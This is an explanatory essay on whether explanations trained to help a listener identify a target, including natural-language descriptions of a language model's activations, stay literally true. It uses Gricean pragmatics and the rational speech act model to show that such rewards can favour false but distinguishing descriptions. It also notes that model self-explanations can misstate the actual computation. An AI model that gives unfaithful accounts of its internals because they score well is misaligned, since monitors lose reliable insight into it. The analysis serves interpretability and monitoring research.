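# Do explanations trained to help a listener identify something stay true?

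## What is an explanation trained on a listener's success?

An explanation trained on a listener's success is a text that one model writes for another. The second model uses the text to attempt a task, and its score becomes the first model's reward. Researchers have applied this method to picture captions, reasons for a classifier's decisions and, in 2026, English descriptions of a language model's internal states. Nobody has to write example explanations or mark the first model's explanations as right or wrong.

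For example, a game might use two photographs, one of a song thrush and one of a gull. The explainer, the model that writes the description, is told that the thrush is the target. The gull is the distractor, or wrong choice. The training listener gets both photographs and the description, then picks a photograph. The explainer gets a reward only if the listener picks the thrush, and training then makes similar descriptions more frequent.

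Suppose the explainer is describing a thrush so that a listener can tell it from a gull. "A bird" is true but leaves the listener guessing, because both are birds. "A brown bird" is true and identifies the thrush. "A robin" is false, but a robin is a small songbird with a brown back, much more like a thrush than a gull, so a listener with any knowledge of birds will still pick the thrush. The explainer therefore gets the same reward for "a robin" as for "a brown bird".

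This is harmless during the game, but it misleads anyone who later reads the description without the gull beside it and takes it as a statement about the photograph. This end reader, who may be a person or another model, believes that the photograph shows a robin.

The game has a standard form in research on language. In Andreas and Klein's *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (2016), both players see two pictures, but only the speaker learns which is the target, and both win if the listener chooses it. In one example, "the owl is wearing a hat" and "the owl is sitting in the ..." both accurately describe the target, a cartoon scene, but only the second lets a human listener choose correctly with high probability, because the other picture has no tree. Andreas and Klein also foresaw that a speaker tuned to an imperfect listener might produce strings that lead to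 the right choice but no longer resemble human language. A message like "a robin" is harder to detect than such strings because it is ordinary English.

### Three tasks for the listener

Picking the target out of a set of candidates is the oldest of the three tasks that matter here. The reward measures how well the description separates the target from the distractors present. "A robin" is enough to identify a robin next to a gull, but not next to another robin. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the distractors determine which distinctions a message has to carry. If a distractor differs from the target in only one detail, the description has to include that detail.

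The listener's task can also be to guess a model's output. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) used a classifier that labels texts, for instance film reviews as positive or negative. An explainer picks out a few words of the review, and a "layperson", either a person or a deliberately simple model, guesses the label from those words. The paper's measure, the communication success rate, is the share of texts on which the guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct. The reward therefore measures how predictable the explanation makes the output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that an explanation may simply restate the answer, so that the listener succeeds without learning why the model gave it.

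*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model's account of itself. The model writes a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and training rewards rules that fit what the model then does. After training, a separate auditor model that read the rules predicted refusals correctly 92% of the time, up from 36%.

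In the third task the listener must rebuild an internal vector. While a language model reads a text, its state at each layer and each position is a long list of numbers, called an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to put an activation into English and a second to recover the numbers from the English alone. If h is the activation, z the text and AR(z) the vector that the second model rebuilds from it, the explainer's reward is

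r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two vectors with a minus sign in front, so that a closer match earns more. There are no distractors here, and Denamganaï stresses that nothing in this training asks a text to rule out any other activation. Distinctive text pays all the same. A text that would suit every activation equally well leaves the listener with nothing better to return than the average activation, and that scores badly.

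### True, informative, faithful, plausible

A description has literal truth if what its words ordinarily mean holds of the thing described. It is informative to the extent that it shifts the listener's belief towards the target. A description can have either property without the other:

| | Identifies the target | Does not identify the target |
|---|---|---|
| True | "a brown bird" | "a bird" |
| False | "a robin" | "a seabird" |

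If the target is a thrush, the explanation "a seabird" is false and leads the listener to pick the gull. The reward depends only on whether the listener picks the right item, but the end reader also needs to know whether the explanation is true.

Denamganaï formalizes a goal that includes both truth and informativeness: of all the statements that are true of an activation, choose the most informative. The informativeness of a statement c is −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of all activations of which c is true. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so μ is 1 and the informativeness is 0. A statement true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9, using natural logarithms. The score is higher when a statement fits fewer activations, which for a listener who takes words literally is much the same as how far the statement shifts belief. Training on a listener's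 success rewards informativeness but doesn't require truth. Rewarding truth alone would be no better, since, as Denamganaï remarks, an explainer could then succeed by saying nothing.

Two further terms apply when the thing to explain is a model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing and unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with none. (Usage varies. In the Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a "plausible" claim is one that is true of the input text, which is literal truth under another name.)

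### Right about the sum, wrong about the processing

An explanation can be true of a model's input and still be unfaithful to how the model processed it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude. When asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the researchers found that Claude had used two parallel paths, one to estimate the total and one to compute the exact last digit. A listener who had to guess Claude's answer from its explanation would still get 95 and be scored as correct.

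Anyone with the text can check claims about the input. Denamganaï distinguishes these from truths determined by the activation itself and from truths about the whole computation, such as what the model plans or intends. People who monitor a model mostly want to know about the whole computation, and the text alone isn't enough to check claims about that.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built a test around this difference. An earlier test gave a model about thirty multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option, and checked whether the explanation correctly reported if the squares marked right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing put the square beside the correct option in thirty questions and beside a wrong option in a final one. When the model got the final question wrong, they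 ran it again without the misleading square. If its answer changed, the square had influenced it, and the explanation should reveal that influence, which can't be determined from the questions alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose explanations are useful but entirely unfaithful. It supposedly highlights the words a classifier relied on, but it actually highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they trust the classifier in the right cases and do better at their own task. Yet every highlight is a made-up claim about how the classifier reasoned. Nobody would build this system on purpose, but a training reward based on user performance would not penalize it.

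### Why reward the listener at all?

Nobody knows how to reward explanations of a model's internals directly for being true, which would be the obvious alternative. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot label explanations as faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the same reason for scoring the rebuilt vector: nobody can check directly whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Researchers can train on cases where the answer is known, such as activations from a model with a secret instruction in its prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this trains the method on only the narrow range of things that researchers already knew how to label.

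Another argument, this one in favor of such training, is that an explanation is useless if it changes no one's guess. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures an explanation's value by how much it helps a student model learn to imitate a teacher model. The student gets explanations during training but not during the test, which makes it hard to score well by slipping the answer into the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and treats predictive help as a measure of faithfulness. In that study, a second model predicts how the first would respond to an altered version of a question, and explanations improved the predictions for every model studied. How much an explanation helps also depends on the listener. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (2025) gives the example of a diagnosis that a doctor can follow in clinical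 markers but a patient needs in plainer terms.

In at least one setting, the reward favors true explanations. Pres and colleagues taught a model to produce flips of named coins, each with its own bias, then trained it to state each coin's bias. The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the stated bias. For k heads in n flips and a stated probability p, that is k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals k/n, the share of heads the model produced, so an honest report gets the highest reward. On coins held out of this training, the R² between stated and actual bias rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This was about as high as when the researchers trained the model on the true biases. But the explanation here is a single number whose meaning is fixed by a formula, and a model explaining something in English has far more freedom in what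 it says.

Eric Chu's post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* puts the case for useful explanations into one line of probability theory:

P(y | x, e) = [P(e | x, y) / P(e | x)] · P(y | x)

Here x is the input, y is the label that the listener has to guess, and e is the explanation. P(y | x) is the listener's probability for the label before reading the explanation, and P(y | x, e) is the probability afterwards. P(e | x, y) is how likely the explainer is to give this explanation when the label is y, and P(e | x) is how likely it is to do so across all labels. The explanation changes the listener's probability only through the ratio of these last two, which Chu calls the explanatory multiplier. If the explainer would have written the same thing for any label, the ratio is 1 and the listener's probability stays the same. Chu concludes that a good explanation must be discriminative,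 and suggests using reinforcement learning to train a model to write explanations that make the listener's guess more accurate.

A made-up example shows how the ratio works. A listener has read a film review and gives a 40% chance that the classifier labelled it negative. The explanation is "the word 'tedious' decided it". Suppose the explainer writes this for 30% of such reviews when the label is negative and for 5% when it is positive. Then P(e | x) is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, the ratio is 0.30/0.15 = 2, and the listener's 40% becomes 80%. The explanation is very useful because the explainer writes it more often when the label is negative. The calculation doesn't depend on whether "tedious" decided the label, so a false explanation written at the same rates would be just as useful.

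In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise the same worry about internal states. A sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. But a reward that permits false statements doesn't necessarily produce them. True descriptions are often distinctive too, and the speaker could have said "a brown bird". In practice, does rewarding the listener's success make statements more distinctive but less accurate?

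## Why can a false description help a listener?

People also identify things with words that are not true of them, and philosophers were studying how this works long before anyone trained a model to do it. Much of the debate starts from Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*. Grice treats talk as a cooperative activity. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point, and he spells this out in four groups of rules, which he calls maxims:

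- **Quantity:** be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
- **Quality:** try to make your contribution true. Don't say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners assume that speakers follow these rules, so they can infer more than the speakers state. In one of Grice's examples, a motorist says that he has run out of petrol and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by doesn't say whether the garage is open, but the answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought it was shut, so the motorist concludes that it is probably open. Grice calls this implied meaning an implicature, and notes that it can be false even when the speaker's statement is true.

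Grice gives special importance to the rule against saying what you believe to be false. People criticize a long-winded speaker more mildly than one who breaks this rule. He considers leaving it off his list of conversational maxims, because the others may apply only if the speaker is already following it. He keeps it because it produces implicatures in much the same way as the others.

The maxims can conflict. Two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France," which is too vague to plan a route with. The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. Quantity required a more exact answer, but the speaker lacked adequate evidence for one, so they followed Quality.

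A speaker who is rewarded when the listener succeeds can do better with a specific statement that is probably false than with a vague one that is true. Suppose the listener must pick the friend's town from a list of ten, all in the South of France, and the speaker earns a reward if the pick is right. The speaker thinks there is a 30% chance that the town is Nice. If the speaker says "somewhere in the South of France", the listener can only choose at random and is right 10% of the time. If the speaker says "in Nice", the listener picks Nice and, by the speaker's estimate, is right 30% of the time. Naming Nice therefore triples the chance of a reward, even though the speaker thinks there is a 70% chance that the statement is false.

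### The man drinking a martini

Donnellan's *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966) gives cases where a false description still picks out the person the speaker means. A guest at a party sees an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The glass contains only water, but the guest has still asked about a particular man, and anyone who knows him can answer.

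Donnellan then has the chairman of a teetotalers' union ask the same question, after hearing that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. The chairman has no particular person in mind. If no one is drinking a martini, his question has no straightforward answer. Donnellan calls the guest's use of the description referential, because it is a tool for directing attention and a name or another description would have worked as well. The chairman's use is attributive, because he wants to know about whoever fits the description.

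The guest made an honest mistake, but Donnellan argues that a speaker can also use a false description knowingly. Suppose a usurper sits on the throne, and a visitor who knows this wants to see him. The visitor asks the usurper's followers, "Is the king in his countinghouse?" They know whom he means, even if they privately agree that the man is not the king. These are thought experiments, and Donnellan concedes that such uses may depend on more normal ones. Speakers normally choose descriptions they believe fit, because a misdescription would normally mislead the audience.

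Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, replied by separating two kinds of reference. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words fit. The semantic referent is whatever the words pick out by their meaning in the language. In the martini case, the speaker's referent is the man with the water, while the semantic referent is whoever is really drinking a martini, or nobody. So the speaker succeeds in referring to the man, although the words don't pick him out. This extends a familiar distinction between what a speaker means and what a sentence means. In an example from the lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, someone who says that the police are around the corner may mean that it is time to leave, although the words state only where the police are.

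In the photograph game, likewise, "a robin" does the job of speaker's reference although the words don't fit the thrush.

Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that semantic reference is of no interest to a listener. Hearers always want to know what the speaker is referring to. When they are cooperating, they go by what the speaker presents as the referent, and in a conflict they go by their own view of what it is. This describes a training listener well enough, but someone who reads the description later may have no way to find out what the speaker had in mind. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a third notion, the public referent, which is the object that the cues available at the time indicate the speaker means. At the party, these cues include the martini glass. In the photograph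 game, they include the picture of the gull, but an end reader who sees only the words "a robin" doesn't have those cues.

*It's for your own good*, by the AI researchers Perrault and Cohen (1981), analyzes inaccurate reference in terms of what speaker and hearer believe, including their mutual beliefs (roughly, what both believe, both believe that the other believes, and so on). The usurper case shows why a program would need more than one layer of belief. The visitor doesn't believe the man is king, but can still call him "the king" if the visitor believes the followers think he is, because the visitor can then predict whom they will take it to mean. If the followers don't think he is king either, the visitor must expect them to recognize whom a visitor would call "the king". At every layer, the program needs to predict correctly how the hearer will take the description, whether or not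 it is true.

### Five cases, and who ends up with a false belief

A false sentence doesn't always leave the listener with a false belief, and a true sentence sometimes does. Five cases are worth keeping apart:

| Case | Example | Are the words true? | Does the listener end with a false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature from a true sentence | "There is a garage round the corner", from someone who knows it is shut | Yes | Yes, that the garage is probably open |
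| Loose speech | "It's 3:10", at 3:08 | No | Usually none that matters |
| Successful misdescription | "The man drinking a martini", about a man drinking water | No | Often, about the drink, but not about which man |
| Convention between two partners | "The robin", between birdwatchers who use it as a nickname for one particular thrush | No | No |
| Lie | "The garage is open", from someone who knows it is shut | No | Yes, if the listener believes it |

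An implicature does no harm when it is true, as it would be if the passer-by had good reason to think the garage was open. A misdescription also does no harm to a listener who already knows the facts, such as a follower who knows the "king" is a usurper.

Conversation partners quickly settle on shared names for things. In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, Brennan and Clark (1996) had pairs of people match picture cards repeatedly. Each pair settled on a way of describing a picture and tended to keep it. For example, pairs who had said "pennyloafer" to tell one shoe from several others often kept saying it when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. "Pennyloafer" was true of the shoe, but a name that both partners have agreed on works even if it is false. Models trained together could settle on such names too.

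An explainer that describes a thrush as "a robin" could be in any of the four cases in which the words are false. It might be using "robin" loosely for any small brown songbird, or it might have mistaken the thrush for a robin. It and its listener might have settled on the word as a label for thrushes. If it represents the bird as a thrush and says "robin" to make the listener believe otherwise, that is closer to a lie. The listener picks the same photograph in all four cases, so a record of listener success can't show which one occurred.

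### Do speakers try to say what is literally true?

Wilson and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, argue that Grice was wrong to include a rule of literal truth, because loose speech is common and harmless. People say that Holland is flat, that a lecture starts at five o'clock when it will start a few minutes later, or that they need a Kleenex when any tissue would do. Grice's theory covers lies, which break the rule secretly, and metaphors, which break it so openly that the listener looks for another meaning. But loose speech doesn't break the rule openly, since listeners don't notice that "Holland is flat" is false.

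On Wilson and Sperber's account, listeners expect relevance instead. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the listener's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. Wilson and Sperber imagine a doctor who could truthfully tell a patient any of three things: "You are ill", "You have flu", or "You have flu or 29 is the square root of 843". "You have flu" is more relevant than "You are ill" because more follows from it. It is also more relevant than the third sentence, which takes more effort to process but has the same consequences, because 29 is not the square root of 843 (29 squared is 841).

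A false sentence can inform a listener. Mary suggests a cycling holiday in Holland to Peter, who is unfit, and adds that Holland is flat. Peter correctly concludes that there will be no mountain roads. It also follows from her words that Holland has no hills at all, which is false, but Peter has no reason to draw that conclusion. Wilson and Sperber agree that listeners want true information, but they apply this requirement to the conclusions a listener draws, not to the literal meaning of the words.

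The philosopher David Lewis had offered a more conservative explanation, that a sentence can be "true enough" by a conversation's standard of precision. Wilson and Sperber reply that many loosely used words, unlike "flat", have no scale of precision. People may call any tissue a "Kleenex", but relaxing the standard doesn't turn another brand into Kleenex. Even where there is a scale, listeners may tolerate imprecision in only one direction. Someone told that a lecture starts at five won't mind if it starts at 5:10, but will feel misled if it starts at 4:50.

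"Robin" is like "Kleenex" here, because a song thrush is not a robin even by a loose standard of precision. Wilson and Sperber's account still explains why "a robin" works in the game. The listener only needs to conclude that the target is not the gull, and that conclusion is true.

### Asking strangers for the time

Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (2002), tested the theory by asking people in public places for the time. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often say "3:10". If nobody rounded, about 20% of answers would still be multiples of five minutes by chance. The researchers therefore estimated the share of people who round as

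share of rounders = (share of answers that are multiples of five − 20%) / 80%

The first experiment compared analogue and digital watches. A rounded time can be easier to read off an analogue watch, so a person who rounds may just be saving effort. On a digital watch, rounding takes more effort than reading out the exact minute. Among male science students at the entrance to a Paris university, 97% of those with analogue watches rounded, but so did 57% of those with digital watches. Those 57% seem to have done extra work to give a less accurate answer. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that they rounded to make the answer easier for the listener.

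Rounding might also be a form of caution, if people don't trust their watches to the minute. The second experiment, in a shopping center in Lille, tested this with people who all wore analogue watches. When the experimenter just asked for the time, 94% rounded. When he held a watch in his hand and said it was going wrong, which suggested that he wanted to set it, only 49% rounded. Laziness and caution may explain why 49% still rounded, but not the difference between the two conditions.

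In the third experiment, in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenter mentioned an appointment when asking passers-by for the time. When the appointment was 16 to 30 minutes away, 97% of people rounded the time, compared with 75% when it was 14 minutes away or less. The experimenter hadn't asked for accuracy, so some passers-by must have worked out for themselves that a couple of minutes would matter more to the person asking when the appointment was close.

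A defender of Grice can accept all these numbers. Van der Henst and colleagues themselves observe that neither Grice nor Lewis expects strict truthfulness in every situation, and strangers asked for the time might be in one that tolerates less. They answer that rounding would then be at best a tolerable weakness, whereas people with digital watches make an extra effort to round. A Gricean could reply that "It's 3:10" ordinarily means "about 3:10", so the speaker has said nothing false. Under Grice's second maxim of Quantity, speakers should also avoid giving more detail than the listener needs. And speakers became more exact when exactness mattered, as one would expect if they care about the truth of what they convey.

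The experiments show that speakers adjust their precision to what the listener is likely to need. They are weaker evidence against a general rule of truthfulness, because every answer counted as inaccurate was probably within a few minutes of the truth. Nobody tested whether strangers would give a time that was wrong by an hour if it led the listener to the right decision. Most importantly for explanations written by models, both theories imply that a description is bad if it leads its reader to a false conclusion that the reader cares about.

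### Saying too much, and saying something true that misleads

Research on how people describe objects offers mixed support for Grice's maxim of Quantity. Dale and Reiter (1995), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, asked how a program should choose the words that single out an object. On one reading of Grice, the program should find the shortest description that fits only the target, but that can require a very long search. They recommended a simpler procedure, which they also considered closer to what people do. The program goes through the target's properties in a fixed order, such as color and then size. It keeps a property if it rules out at least one remaining distractor, and it stops when no distractors are left.

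Suppose the target is a small brown bird and the distractors are a large white gull and a large brown owl. The program checks color first, and "brown" rules out the gull. It then checks size, and "small" rules out the owl. "The small bird" would have been enough, but the program produces "the small brown bird" because it never removes a word it has added. This description can't be false if the program's data are right, because the program picks only from a list of the target's properties. An explainer that writes free text and learns from a reward isn't restricted to such a list.

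People also say more than they need to. In *Do Speakers and Listeners Observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (2006), Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira found that speakers gave unnecessary detail almost a third of the time. Listeners rated the overlong descriptions no worse than the concise ones, but their eye movements suggested that the extra words briefly confused them. They concluded that people follow the maxim only moderately. Degen and colleagues later argued that redundant words can be useful to a listener. The presence of a word in a human description therefore doesn't show that it was necessary for identification.

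Readers may look for a reason behind each detail. Grice doubted whether the rule against saying too much was needed, but he noted that hearers may be misled if they think the extra information has some particular point. He also described a teacher's reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter says only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. Both statements may be true, but the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because a teacher with anything better to report would have included it.

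An explanation can mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an explainer has to describe one application so that a listener can tell it from another. It writes, "The applicant has lived at the same address for nine years." This is true, and it identifies the application because the other applicant has just moved. But a loan officer who later reads the sentence as an explanation of the model's decision will assume that the nine years counted in the applicant's favor, when the model may have ignored them.

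In a passage that Wilson and Sperber quote, Lewis says that a speaker can spread all sorts of misinformation without saying anything untrue, by exploiting what a hearer believes about the speaker's purposes. In the loan example, the officer is misled without anyone intending it. The reward selected the sentence because it separated two applications, but the officer assumes that someone chose it because it mattered to the decision. Checking whether each sentence is literally true would not catch this error.

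A reader who knew how the explainer chose the sentence could avoid the mistake. Grice says that a speaker can cancel an implicature, for example by adding a clause, and that the context can also cancel it. A note saying that the sentence was written only to tell two applications apart would cancel the implicature here. The loan officer would then have less reason to infer anything from the address, but might also see less point in reading the explanation.

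### The training listener and the end reader

Whether a false description does harm depends on what the listener wants to know. Wilson and Sperber give the example of a lecture that will start sometime between five o'clock and ten past. "The lecture starts at five o'clock" is a good answer for a student who wants to know whether it starts at five or six. It is a bad answer for a radio technician who is about to broadcast the lecture live and will act on the exact minute. A training listener choosing between two photographs is like the student, but the end reader is often like the technician and draws conclusions that the game never tested.

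People in conversation can also correct a misdescription. Donnellan imagines a speaker who asks whether the man carrying a walking stick is the professor of history, when the man is really carrying an umbrella. Anyone who can see this can correct the speaker and still answer the question. In the photograph game, the listener can only pick a photograph, so it cannot correct the speaker even if it recognizes that the bird is a thrush.

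Now suppose the descriptions go into a photo archive, and a biologist searches it to count robins. Like the chairman of the teetotalers' union, the biologist cares whether anything fits the description, so the false description makes the count one too high.

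## When does the rational speech act model choose a false utterance?

The rational speech act (RSA) model is a probabilistic version of Grice's account of conversation. In it, speakers choose words by simulating a listener, and listeners interpret words by simulating a speaker. Because the model gives every description a numerical score, we can calculate when a speaker would prefer "a robin" to "a brown bird", and how much the speaker would have to care about truth to reverse that preference.

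Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build the model in three layers. The lowest is a literal listener, L0, who takes words at face value:

L0(t | u) ∝ f(u, t) · P(t)

The utterance is u, t is a candidate for the target, and P(t) is how likely the listener thought t was before hearing anything. The meaning function f(u, t) is 1 if u is true of t and 0 if it isn't. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each candidate by the total for all candidates gives probabilities that add up to 1.

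The speaker, S1, knows the target and simulates L0:

S1(u | t) ∝ exp(a · [ln L0(t | u) − cost(u)])

The expression in square brackets is the utterance's utility. It rises with the probability L0 assigns to the target, and falls if the utterance is long or otherwise takes effort to produce. The number a sets how strongly the speaker favours utterances with higher utility. At a = 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at very large a almost always chooses the utterance with the highest utility. Training an explainer on listener success pushes it towards large a.

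At the top is a pragmatic listener, L1, who asks which target would have led S1 to say u:

L1(t | u) ∝ S1(u | t) · P(t)

Suppose a speaker may use one word to single out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. "Blue" fits two of the objects, so L0 gives each a 50% chance, while "circle" fits only one. With a = 1 and no costs, a speaker who means the blue circle therefore says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "square" also fits two objects. On hearing "blue", L1 gives the blue square a 60% chance, (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

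*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the model on 745 people, each of whom saw one set of three objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. Another bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third also bet on which object a speaker meant, but the word was one they didn't know. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, and the model used them as P(t). The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100.

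Frank and Goodman's speaker formula covers only words that apply to the target, and their sample question offers a choice between "blue" and "circle", both of which are true of the target. These results therefore don't show that people avoid false words.

### Truth by assumption

"A seabird" is false of the thrush, so f is 0 and L0 gives the thrush a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so S1 gives "a seabird" a probability of 0 as a description of the thrush, however short or easy to say it is. "A robin" is false of both the thrush and the gull, so L0's probabilities would be 0 divided by 0, and the modeller has to leave it out.

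Scontras and colleagues show that, with equal priors, the speaker's rule is a product:

S1(u | t) ∝ truth × informativeness^a × economy^a

An utterance's informativeness is 1 divided by the number of candidates it is true of, and its economy is higher when it takes less effort to produce. Truth needs no exponent because its value is either 0 or 1, and raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged. A speaker who tries harder to be informative therefore never becomes less truthful. Scontras and colleagues connect this with the special status Grice gave to truthfulness.

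The rule also applies to a speaker who is unsure of the facts and maximizes the average of ln L0 over the possibilities. In the example of the friend's town, "somewhere in the South of France" leaves ten towns to choose from and scores ln 0.1, or about −2.3. "In Nice" might be false, so its average is minus infinity. The RSA speaker therefore stays vague, although naming Nice would lead the listener to the right town more often. The logarithm makes the penalty for a confident error unlimited, while a reward that just counts correct picks has no such penalty.

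Speakers in the standard model are truthful because the modeller put an infinite penalty on false utterances. The model gives no reason to expect an explainer to be truthful when its listener responds sensibly to false words.

### The thrush and the gull in numbers

Most listeners would think "robin" a worse word for a gull than for a thrush. A graded semantics represents this by letting f take any value between 0 and 1, as a degree of fit. The fits in this table are made up, and the last two columns follow from them with equal priors and no costs:

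| Description | Fit to thrush | Fit to gull | L0 picks the thrush | S1's choice at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a bird" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% | 0.1% |
| "a brown bird" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 36% |
| "a robin" | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95.2% | 64% |

"A robin" fits the thrush badly but fits the gull far worse, so L0 assigns the thrush a probability of 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. At a = 1, the speaker chooses "a robin" only slightly more often than "a brown bird" (40% to 38%), but at a = 30 the split is 85% to 15%.

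For one target t and one distractor d, with equal priors, the general formula is

L0(t | u) = 1 / (1 + f(u, d) / f(u, t))

Listener success depends only on the ratio of the two fits, while truth depends on how well the utterance fits the target. If both fits for "a robin" were a hundred times smaller, the listener would still be right 95.2% of the time. With several distractors, the formula adds up one such ratio for each.

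It may seem odd that a poor fit costs the speaker so little. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, split the speaker's utility into a truth term and an informativeness term, and the same split works with graded fits:

ln L0(t | u) = ln f(u, t) − ln [f(u, t) + f(u, d)]

The truth term subtracts 1.61 from the score for "a robin" because it fits the thrush poorly. The informativeness term adds 1.56 because the words fit hardly anything in the scene, which brings the total to −0.05. "A brown bird" loses only 0.11 on the truth term but gains nothing for informativeness, so its total is −0.11, which is worse. If meanings were simply true or false, the truth term for "a robin" would be minus infinity, and no gain in informativeness could make up for it.

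### How much truth has to count

One remedy is to charge extra for poor fit:

utility = ln L0(t | u) + w · ln f(u, t)

The weight w sets how much truth counts beyond its effect on the listener. "A robin" now scores −0.049 − 1.609w, and "a brown bird" scores −0.105 − 0.105w. The two are equal at w = 0.038, and above that the true description scores higher. "A bird" scores −0.693 − 0.051w, so it scores higher than "a robin" only when w exceeds about 0.41.

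How much accuracy the listener loses when the speaker is truthful therefore depends on the best true description available. A speaker who can say "a brown bird" needs only a slight preference for truth to choose it, and the listener's success falls from 95% to 90%. If "a bird" is the only true option, that preference must be eleven times as strong, and the listener can only guess.

A speaker can also care about truth alone. *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability* defines a "literal speaker", who chooses messages in proportion to their truth value and to how readily they come to mind. If all three descriptions come to mind equally easily, this speaker says "a bird", the least useful description, 46% of the time, "a brown bird" 44% and "a robin" 10%.

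The ranking depends on the distractor. Suppose a brown owl replaces the gull, and only the fit of "a brown bird" to the distractor changes, to 0.9. Or suppose the distractor is a real robin, which "a brown bird" fits at 0.7 and "a robin" at 0.98.

| Distractor | "a bird" | "a brown bird" | "a robin" | Weight w above which a true description wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 50% | 90% | 95% | 0.038 |
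| Brown owl | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0.41 |
| Robin | 50% | 56% | 17% | 0 |

With the owl as the distractor, color doesn't help the listener tell the photographs apart, so the speaker has no good alternative to the false description. But "a robin" would lead the listener to the wrong photograph if the distractor were a real robin. A harder distractor can therefore create or remove a reason to say something false, depending on which words it shares with the target.

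A better true description also solves the problem. If "a small brown songbird" fits the thrush at 0.9 and the gull at 0.02, the listener succeeds 97.8% of the time, and the speaker prefers it to "a robin" even at w = 0. But if the penalty for its extra words exceeds 0.027 in utility, the speaker prefers "a robin" again, so a penalty on length can favor a false description.

### Graded meanings and redundant words

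Linguists had other reasons to relax the strict truth requirement. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) introduced graded meanings into RSA to explain why people say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" is enough. Suppose a size word scores 0.8 for an object it truly describes and 0.2 for one it doesn't, while a color word scores 0.99 or 0.01. If the pins are big blue, big red and small blue, the listener gives the small pin a probability of 0.48 after hearing "small" and 0.50 after hearing "small blue". The color word is logically redundant but still helps a little, because people apply size words less reliably than color words.

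Degen and colleagues tested this by having pairs of people play a reference game through a chat box, where speakers could write anything. In 2,076 descriptions, speakers added unnecessary color words more often than unnecessary size words, and added more of both when the objects on screen varied more. The fitted model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with the proportions in each condition. In a second experiment, people were more likely to mention an object's color when that color was unusual for the object, as with a blue banana.

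Raising a makes false words rarer in this model, whereas it made the false description of the thrush more common. At a = 1, the model speaker describes the small blue pin with at least one false word about 40% of the time. At a = 30, close to the value that best fitted the people in the first experiment, it almost never does. The two cases differ because each adjective in this model has only two possible fits, one for objects it is true of and one for objects it is false of. A color or size word that is false of the target fits it no better than it fits any distractor, so it can't single the target out. "Robin" can single out the thrush because it fits the thrush better than the gull, even though it is false of both.

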